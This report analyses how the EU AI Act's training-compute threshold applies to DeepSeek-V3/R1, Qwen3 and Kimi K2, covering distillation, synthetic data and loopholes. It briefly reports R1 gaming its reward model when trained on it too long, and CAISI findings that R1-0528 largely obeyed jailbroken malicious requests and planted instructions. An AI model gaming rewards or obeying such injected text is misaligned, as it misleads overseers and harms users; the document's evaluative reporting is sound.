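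The more common algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. This saves DeepSeek chip time but does not change the compute counted toward the EU threshold, because the European Commission lets providers exclude the training of such "value functions".

### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek first applied this procedure directly to the V3 base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Its answers also grew much longer. It wrote out intermediate steps, checked them and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

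Guo and colleagues call the model's improvement during training "self-evolution", which slightly overstates the algorithm's role. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait" also became much more common after about step 8,000, so some of that change may come from the new limit. The base model also contributed a lot. Its pre-training data contained large amounts of maths and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Training strengthened some of the solution methods that the base model could already produce, which helps explain why reinforcement learning took so little compute. A developer without a base model as good as V3's should not expect the same result from the same amount of compute.

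R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It was also weak outside reasoning tasks, scoring 12.2% on a code-editing test, Aider-Polyglot, where V3 had scored 49.6%. So DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand examples of reasoning, which came from R1-Zero and which V3 and human annotators had tidied up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on the result, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
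3. It sampled answers from that model, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the V3 base again from the start.
4. It ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

For the last stage, DeepSeek trained separate networks, called reward models, to score answers that no program can check. It used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When it used them for longer, R1 learned to get high scores from the reward model while its programming results got worse.

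### What R1 gained

The table compares V3, R1-Zero and R1 with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model on sale at the time. Scores are percentages except for the Codeforces rating, which estimates a programmer's skill from contest results. LiveCodeBench also consists of programming problems. DeepSeek took o1's scores from published reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

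| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on competition maths and programming but fell well short on factual recall. It gained only seven points over V3 on software repair, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because the tests take too long to run.

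AIME 2024 is the weakest evidence of these tests because its problems were public before V3's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with maths test questions, but says its filter can't catch paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, is a better check because it took place after the training data ended. V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1 78.8%, so most of the gain looks real. In independent testing, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena on 24 January 2025, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers.

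V3 had been a borderline case for "high-impact capabilities". R1's case was considerably stronger, at least in reasoning.

### How much compute R1 added

The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint puts the cost of R1 at 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of them (512 chips for about 198 hours), the fine-tuning data 5,000, and R1 itself 41,000. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation from the Commission's H100 example, that comes to

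147,000 x 3,600 x (9.89 x 10^14) x 0.5 ≈ 2.6 x 10^23 FLOP,

or about 5% of V3's total on the same assumptions.

The true figure is probably lower. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so 50% utilisation is optimistic for reinforcement learning. A rough count from the architecture also gives a lower figure. R1-Zero's training produced 10,400 x 512, or about 5.3 million, answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, a high guess, that makes 53 billion tokens. Each token needed one forward pass to generate it, another through the older copy of the model, and a full training pass, or roughly 410 billion operations in all. The total is about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of the hardware-based estimate for R1-Zero.

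Either way, the added compute is well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates. For V3, that margin is more than 10^24 FLOP, at least four times all the compute DeepSeek added for R1. The doubling of V3's AIME score would therefore not show up in the legal count.

Some of the 147,000 hours may not count. The Commission includes all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. This covers the updates and the generation of sampled answers, including wrong ones, since GRPO uses both right and wrong answers. The 5,000 hours of data generation also count, including the time spent on answers that DeepSeek rejected. DeepSeek can leave out the training of its reward models. It can also leave out its trial runs on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, as long as they helped only by teaching the staff something. Running a finished reward model to score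 answers probably counts, because the exclusion is worded to cover only training.

R1-Zero is harder to classify. The calculation below includes it because it clearly contributed to R1's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test. However, the Commission excludes the training of parent models used in distillation, and R1 used none of R1-Zero's weights and learned from it only through text it had generated. The same argument covers the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, because DeepSeek went back to the V3 base afterwards. Excluding both would remove more than two-thirds of R1's compute.

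### One running total for V3, R1 and their successors

Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, DeepSeek's V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 count as a single model because DeepSeek built all four on one pre-trained base. They have separate names, and people comparing benchmark scores treat them as separate models, but their training compute counts toward one total. That total also includes R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1.

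| Stage | H800 chip-hours | FLOP at 50% utilisation | FLOP at 38.9% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | 5.0 x 10^24 | 3.9 x 10^24 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.8 x 10^23 | 1.4 x 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 8.9 x 10^21 | 6.9 x 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 7.3 x 10^22 | 5.7 x 10^22 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | 5.2 x 10^24 | 4.1 x 10^24 |

After R1, the shared total was 41% to 52% of the threshold. Including the later versions requires assuming how much compute they used. If R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 each used as much as R1, the total at 50% utilisation would be 6.0 x 10^24 FLOP. If each used five times as much, it would be 9.2 x 10^24, still below 10^25. To reach the threshold at the same utilisation, the three together would have needed about 2.7 million further chip-hours, nearly as many as V3's entire training.

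The rule does constrain a developer that keeps improving one base model, because the compute for each release adds to the same total. A few more releases on the V3 base would bring that total past 10^25 FLOP if their reinforcement learning used ten or twenty times as much compute as R1's. But a new pre-training run starts a new lifecycle, so the count restarts. A developer close to the threshold therefore has some reason to pre-train a new model, although it would probably want a better base model anyway.

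V3.1 and V3.2 came out after 2 August 2025, but they seem to share V3's 2027 deadline because they are later stages of the same model, and the Commission gives older models the extra time "throughout their entire lifecycle".

### CAISI's tests of the DeepSeek models

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three of these versions (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

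A later NIST page about a different Chinese model lists some of the scores side by side. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking skill, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
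| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |

DeepSeek more than doubled its score on software repair between R1 and V3.1 without a new pre-training run. All the models score within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, so that test would hardly help identify which are at the frontier.

R1's 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified is about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported using Agentless, a fixed procedure that leads a model through the repair step by step. The gap probably comes from the different set-up, since CAISI's tests of this kind usually have the model work as an agent with tools, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 can't use tools. Whoever applies the Act's capability test will have to choose a set-up, and that choice seems to change R1's score by more than 20 points.

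CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

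The US Commerce Secretary introduced the results with the claim that "American AI dominates". The evaluation compared R1 with models released months later, so the results can't establish how R1 compared with the frontier in January. The software and hacking results are still good evidence that DeepSeek was behind by September. When NIST assessed a later DeepSeek model in 2026, it estimated that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months. The security failings are less relevant to classification under the AI Act, which doesn't depend on a model's safeguards.

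### Compute spent after training

Much of R1's advantage over V3 depends on extra computation while the model is in use. At roughly 80 billion operations per token, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 x 10^13 FLOP, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes twenty times as much. Reinforcement learning made that extra computation worthwhile, since the base model could make little use of it. Under the AI Act, however, only the compute a developer uses for training counts toward the threshold. About five billion long answers would use as much compute as all of V3's training, and none of it would count unless DeepSeek trained a model on those answers.

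Users can also raise a model's accuracy without changing its weights or adding training compute, by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. When DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% with a single answer per question to 86.7%. Article 3(64) compares capabilities with those "recorded" in the most advanced models, but does not specify how much computation a model may use to show them.

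*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU threshold and its American and British counterparts and finds that none of them accounts for run-time compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at run time. The Commission's counting rules cover the first three at least partly, because they include the compute used to train reused weights, but they don't cover the fourth. Ansari suggests that heavy run-time computation might let a model trained on 10^24 FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10^26. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and R1's results don't show a gain close to a hundredfold.

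Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was only meant to pick out models for closer inspection, and Ansari himself keeps it as a first filter. A capability evaluation would detect R1's reasoning if the testers let the model write at length. But nothing prompts anyone to run that evaluation on a model below the threshold, so the gap is in what triggers an evaluation, not in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

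Regulating run-time compute directly would be difficult for an open-weight model. Ansari lists twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI use, and judges that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Most of that evidence comes from large cloud providers, which can see their customers' requests. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 privately, and DeepSeek cannot then see or limit how many tokens the model generates.

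## Qwen3: training on text written by other models

The Chinese company Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in spring 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes eight models. Six are dense, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and two are mixture-of-experts models. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Each of its layers has 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them.

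Alibaba trained all eight Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Older Qwen models wrote or cleaned trillions of those tokens, so the Commission's rules on synthetic data and distillation matter more for Qwen3 than for V3.

### Training compute across the family

For the largest model, the shortcut with active parameters gives

6 x (2.2 x 10^10) x (3.6 x 10^13) ≈ 4.8 x 10^24 FLOP,

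or just under half the threshold. Alibaba's account of pre-training gives no chip-hours, so outsiders can't check this with the hardware method. If the attention cost that the shortcut leaves out adds 13%, as it did for V3, the total is 5.4 x 10^24. Alibaba used longer passages (32,768 tokens instead of 4,096) in the last stage of pre-training, which raises the cost per token, but that stage covered only hundreds of billions of tokens.

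The same calculation gives 6.9 x 10^24 FLOP for the dense 32-billion-parameter model, more than for the largest model. The table shows the four strongest models' scores in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3.0 x 10^24 | 64.0 | 70.4 | 63.5 |
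| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 x 10^23 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 6.9 x 10^24 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 4.8 x 10^24 | 71.1 | 81.5 | 70.7 |

Among the Qwen3 models, which were trained on the same data, the one that used the most compute is not the most capable. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth as much pre-training compute as Qwen3-32B but scored within about three points of it on all three tests, partly because it was later trained on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models.

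Each of the eight models had its own pre-training run, and the Act counts compute separately for each model. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to their combined total of about 1.8 x 10^25 FLOP.

Post-training probably added little compute. Alibaba's reinforcement learning for reasoning used only 3,995 questions with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, but the step counts are not directly comparable because Alibaba used a large batch and many answers per question.

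### Results at release

Alibaba compared Qwen3-235B-A22B with four reasoning models, three of which appear below. LiveBench is a mixed test with regularly updated questions, and BFCL measures how well a model calls software tools. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.1 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
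| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 86.7 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,056 | 2,029 | 1,891 | 2,001 |
| BFCL v3 | 70.8 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 |

Qwen3 beat R1 on 17 of the 23 benchmarks in Alibaba's full comparison, with 60% as many active parameters. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, on 8 of the 23, mostly in programming, tool use and multilingual reasoning, but was 13 points behind it on graduate-level science.

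The Codeforces ratings deserve less weight than the other results. Alibaba let models make up to eight attempts at each problem, and the rating it gave o1 is 170 points below the one DeepSeek cited. Even so, Qwen3's legal position at release was much like V3's. Qwen3 was in the leading group but did not match the best model in every area.

### The cost of synthetic text

Alibaba relied heavily on its previous generation of models, Qwen2.5, to prepare the pre-training data. A version that can read images extracted text from many PDF documents, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model cleaned it up, producing trillions of tokens. General, mathematical and programming versions wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. A separate system labelled over 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and safety, so that Alibaba could choose and mix individual pieces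 of training text.

The Guidelines treat this work differently depending on the threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Two of its worked examples are models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 36 trillion tokens. These figures fit the smallest Qwen3 models, though the Commission does not name them. It calculates the examples' training compute as 1.3 x 10^23 and 3.7 x 10^23 FLOP, adding nothing for synthetic data.

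The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. A failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer throws away the results and only learns from the experiment. In practice, it could be hard to tell discarded samples from a failed experiment.

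Public synthetic text is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, the exemption lets a developer lower its compute count by publishing text its own models wrote.

At two operations per parameter, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense Qwen2.5 model, needs about 1.4 x 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. Qwen3-235B-A22B was about 5.2 x 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold, so crossing it would have taken

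(5.2 x 10^24) / (1.4 x 10^11) ≈ 36 trillion generated tokens,

as many as in the whole training set. Smaller generators would have had to write even more. Since Alibaba describes the synthetic part only as "trillions", the amount it kept can't account for the gap. The amount it threw away might, as the illustrative figures below show.

| Work done by a dense 72-billion-parameter model | Added compute (FLOP) | Total for Qwen3-235B-A22B (FLOP) |
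|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 x 10^24 |
| Writes 5 trillion tokens, all kept | 7.2 x 10^23 | 5.5 x 10^24 |
| Writes 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion kept | 2.9 x 10^24 | 7.6 x 10^24 |
| Writes 50 trillion tokens, 5 trillion kept | 7.2 x 10^24 | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| Labels 30 trillion tokens, writes nothing | 4.3 x 10^24 | 9.1 x 10^24 |

Cleaning up existing text takes roughly twice as much compute per token as writing from a short prompt, because the model also has to read the old version.

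The Guidelines don't mention labelling, but it seems to fall under their general rule that compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. Alibaba doesn't give the size of its labelling model, but it would have had little reason to use a 72-billion-parameter one, which would have used nearly as much compute as the training run. A 7-billion-parameter model would have added about 4 x 10^23 FLOP.

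Qwen3 was therefore probably well below the threshold even with all this work included. Outsiders cannot calculate how far below because Alibaba has not published the size of the models that generated the text or the share of text it discarded.

### What a distilled model inherits

When a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, the developer can leave out the compute that trained the teacher, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. This exclusion keeps Qwen3-235B-A22B below the threshold. By the shortcut, training Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens took about 7.8 x 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to Qwen3-235B-A22B's own pre-training would bring the total to 1.25 x 10^25 FLOP.

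Qwen2.5 may itself have learned from earlier models, and those from others. If the compute of every earlier model counted, the total would grow with each generation, and in time even a tiny model would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Leaving out the teacher's compute avoids this, and it saves developers from estimating the compute of a teacher that someone else trained. The drawback is that a student's count gives little idea of its ability.

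Alibaba put Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B through all four stages of its post-training, then used them as teachers for the six smaller Qwen3 models. The students first trained on answers the teachers had written. Each student then wrote its own answers, and Alibaba adjusted it so that its probabilities for each possible next token came closer to the teacher's. This took a tenth of the chip-hours of the four-stage post-training, and Alibaba reports that it also gave better results than reinforcement learning.

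The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are an even clearer case. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama, on answers that R1 had written. The table uses Alibaba's test results to compare the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size and had no such training. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

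| Benchmark | R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 18.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 15.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.5 | 30.7 |
| BFCL v3 | 53.5 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 84.1 |

The smaller model learned to reason at length like R1 and became far better at mathematics, but worse at using tools and following instructions. It still scored well below R1's 70.0% on AIME 2025.

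The legal count would barely reflect the gain. It includes the roughly 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP used to train the Qwen2.5 weights that DeepSeek started from. If DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples (the number it used to fine-tune R1) of 5,000 tokens each, generating them with R1 and training on them once would add about 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03%. The count excludes the 4 to 5 x 10^24 FLOP used to train R1 and its V3 base.

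### Allegations of extraction from American models

In these cases the developers openly described their teacher models. Since 2024, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of secretly distilling closed American models, whose terms of use forbid it. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (The Straits Times, April 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had faced such accusations, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect the practice. A draft bill would direct the US government to identify offenders and consider sanctions.

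The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies allege that six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting no later than late 2024. They believe that the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and link it to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and, more loosely, to Alibaba's "Qwen family".

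According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that the developers bought access through a grey market of intermediaries, spread their requests across pools of premium accounts and removed identifying information. Their warning signs include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Such signs can reveal bulk collection, but not whether the text was used in a particular training run.

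In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report, which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The foreword attributes the evidence on proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to federal investigations, and lists the September advisory among the research the committees reviewed. The two documents therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The committees also received classified briefings, which the public can't assess.

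The developers' own papers give a different picture, at least in what they leave out. *Qwen3 Technical Report* names only Alibaba's models as sources of synthetic data and reasoning examples. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data included web pages with OpenAI models' answers, which gave it a way to inherit capability without any secret campaign. Because those pages were public, they add nothing to the compute count.

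If the allegations are true, the compute that counts toward the threshold hardly changes. The Guidelines include the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, with no exception for passes run on someone else's chips, so a developer would have to add the compute that OpenAI or Anthropic used to answer its requests. If the teacher model needed 10^12 FLOP per token, as a dense model with 500 billion parameters would, ten billion tokens would add 10^22 FLOP, or a thousandth of the threshold. To push Qwen3-235B-A22B over the threshold, Alibaba would have had to extract about five trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than "billions" suggests. The compute used to train the American teacher models, some of which probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, would not count.

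The alleged billions of tokens could still matter a great deal for capability. They are a tiny fraction of a pre-training set of 14.8 trillion tokens, but they could supply a whole post-training run with reasoning examples, since 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens come to only four billion. That would make low training compute a poorer guide to how efficient these developers are, because a newcomer without access to a strong teacher model would need more compute for the same result. Classification by capability would not change, because the comparison in Article 3(64) of the AI Act is based on what models can do, regardless of where they learned it.

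The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3, saying it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, so access can't have added much to the total. The larger omission would be what the American companies spent building the teacher models.

Several links in the argument have not been publicly proven. The advisory's summary gives one total for six companies over nearly two years. It doesn't break that total down by model or estimate how much worse V3, R1 or any Qwen model would have been without the extracted text. The claim about R1 is the most plausible, given the timing and scale, but R1-Zero came close to R1 in mathematics without training on a teacher's reasoning examples.

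Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that the House committees also criticise American data-labelling companies for supplying Chinese developers. Examples that people write can improve a model too, and writing them adds no floating-point operations to the count.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Early in 2025, before the Guidelines appeared, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined how developers could stay below the EU threshold and the one in a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Their paper, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, offers regulators two options for students of stronger models. One is to put a student in the stricter class whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would stop a company from avoiding the stricter class by training a very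 large model in private and selling only a smaller one distilled from it. The Guidelines don't prevent this, since they exclude the teacher's training compute.

The other option is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to tenfold, which would bring the EU threshold down to 10^24 FLOP. The evidence for tenfold is thin. Part of it comes from student models that were 7.5 or 10 times smaller than their teachers, and Pistillo and Villalobos assume that the students' capabilities are comparable to the teachers'. One experiment they plot compares models at equal performance and shows a saving of 60%, which would justify a threshold of about 4 x 10^24 FLOP instead.

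Neither option works well on the models here. Qwen2.5-72B and R1 were both below 10^25 FLOP, so the teacher rule would not cover Qwen3 or the R1-distilled models. It would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba only if the Commission could prove that they had trained on the outputs of American models above the threshold, which is disputed. A 10^24 threshold would cover Qwen3-235B-A22B, but also Qwen3-8B at 1.7 x 10^24, a small model far from the frontier. A 4 x 10^24 threshold would cover Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, and whether it covered V3 would depend on the estimate of its training compute.

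Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the United States to count fine-tuning compute only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derived the figure from a scaling law in which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest statistically detectable improvement. R1 is a counterexample, since this rule would have ignored all the compute that DeepSeek added to V3 to make it. The EU is stricter and counts all fine-tuning.

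Pistillo and Villalobos also propose adjusting for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. They estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. The Guidelines don't adjust for this reduction, so an expanded model can be more capable than its total training compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual at run time can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They recommend that regulators take this into account when calculating thresholds.

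## Kimi K2: a trillion parameters and little training compute

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 with open weights in July 2025. The model has just over a trillion parameters, about 55% more than DeepSeek-V3, but its pre-training took slightly less compute than V3's. Moonshot built it for agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps to finish a task. The company followed it with K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 within a year.

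### Counting the compute

K2's design closely follows V3's. Both have 61 layers and experts of the same size, and both send each token through eight routed experts and one shared one. Moonshot raised the number of routed experts per layer from 256 to 384, used experts in 60 layers instead of 58, and halved the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) to 64. The experts therefore store

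385 experts x 44 million x 60 layers ≈ 1.02 trillion parameters,

of which any one token uses

9 experts x 44 million x 60 layers ≈ 24 billion.

The attention layers and other shared parts bring the active total to 32.6 billion, or 3.1% of the model, against 5.5% for V3.

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, the company's technical report, put the pre-training data at 15.5 trillion tokens. On active parameters, the shortcut gives

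6 x (3.26 x 10^10) x (1.55 x 10^13) ≈ 3.0 x 10^24 FLOP,

slightly below V3's 3.3 x 10^24. On all stored parameters it gives 9.7 x 10^25, almost ten times the threshold and 32 times the realistic figure.

The corrections are small. Counting attention raised V3's estimate 13% above the shortcut figure. The same increase would bring K2 to 3.4 x 10^24 FLOP, though K2 has half as many attention heads and probably needs a smaller correction. Moonshot also ran two final training stages on 460 billion tokens in total. Bai and colleagues don't say whether the 15.5 trillion tokens include these stages, but they change the total by only 3%. They also don't report chip-hours, so outsiders can't use the hardware method to check the estimate. To reach 10^25 FLOP, K2 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times what Moonshot reported.

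Moonshot had a language model rephrase some of the pre-training text so that K2 could learn more from it. The compute for this counts toward the EU threshold if the rephrased text is private. A dense 72-billion-parameter model would use roughly 2.9 x 10^11 FLOP to read and rewrite each token. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about 23 trillion rewritten tokens, more than the whole training set, to push K2 over the threshold.

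### What the Muon optimiser changes

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors measured during training into changes to the parameters. Most developers have used AdamW, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and sets each parameter's step size separately. Moonshot used Muon, which calculates the changes for a whole grid of parameters together.

Mathematically, any change to a grid is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength. In a typical AdamW-style update, a few strong directions dominate. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones. In the version that *Muon* (2025), a separate study of the optimiser, tested, the software repeatedly replaces each strength s with

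3.4445 s - 4.7750 s^3 + 2.0315 s^5.

After five rounds, strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7.

Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result. To make Muon work on larger models, the company added weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) and adjusted the step size for each grid of parameters. In *Muon*, the optimiser likewise reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of AdamW's operations. *AdaMuon* (2025) found a smaller gain on a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model, where its results imply that Muon reached the same loss in about 29% less time than Adam, AdamW's close relative.

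All of these experiments used models much smaller than K2, and nobody has published a trillion-parameter AdamW run for comparison. Other developers have still adopted Muon for their own large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, as well as DeepSeek-V4, among these models.

At this scale, Muon can make training unstable by letting attention scores grow too large. Each score measures how relevant one token is to another, and is calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, which come from two grids of parameters. Muon tends to make both grids grow, so the scores grow faster than either grid. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, checks each attention head after every update and shrinks its two grids if the head's largest score exceeds 100.

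The correction acted on 12.7% of K2's attention heads at least once during the first 70,000 of about 231,000 updates, and on none after that. Bai and colleagues report that the whole run had no sudden jumps in loss. They also trained two small models, one with the correction and one without, and saw a negligible difference between them. MuonClip let Moonshot use Muon on a model of this size, though it doesn't itself save tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another mixture-of-experts model, describes using the same fix.

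Muon also adds operations, and their number depends on all the stored parameters because every expert needs updating. For one of an expert's three grids, five rounds take about 7 x 10^11 FLOP. K2 has about 69,000 such grids, so Muon adds about 1.1 x 10^22 FLOP over the full run, or 0.4% of pre-training compute. *Motif 3* reports that some Muon software repeats the calculation on every chip that shares a grid. Ten copies would still add less than 4%. NVIDIA ran K2's training on 256 of its chips and found that Muon was only very slightly slower than AdamW.

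Muon leaves the number of operations per token almost unchanged, but the model learns more from each token. If the twofold saving holds at K2's size, reaching the same result with AdamW would have taken about 6 x 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.0 x 10^24, still below the EU threshold.

K2's base model and V3's used nearly the same amount of pre-training compute, so their results can be compared. In Moonshot's tests, K2 scored 69.2% on MMLU-Pro against V3's 60.6%, and 35.3% on SimpleQA against 26.5%. V3 scored slightly higher on graduate-level science. Moonshot had changed the optimiser, the data and the number of experts, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

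### Training for tool use

Moonshot needed examples of models using tools, but few were available. It started with more than 3,000 real tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and had models invent over 20,000 more in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then generated thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools, and wrote tasks for the agents with marking schemes.

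Language models played the users, and a simulator supplied the tools' replies, including occasional failures. Another model graded each attempt, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, Moonshot also ran real code in isolated environments. This process produced tens of thousands of training examples.

Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. It turned many GitHub issues and proposed code changes into training environments, with tests to check K2's fixes, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 of them at once. When no program could check an answer, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. K2 learned to act in many short steps, unlike R1, whose answers had grown much longer during training.

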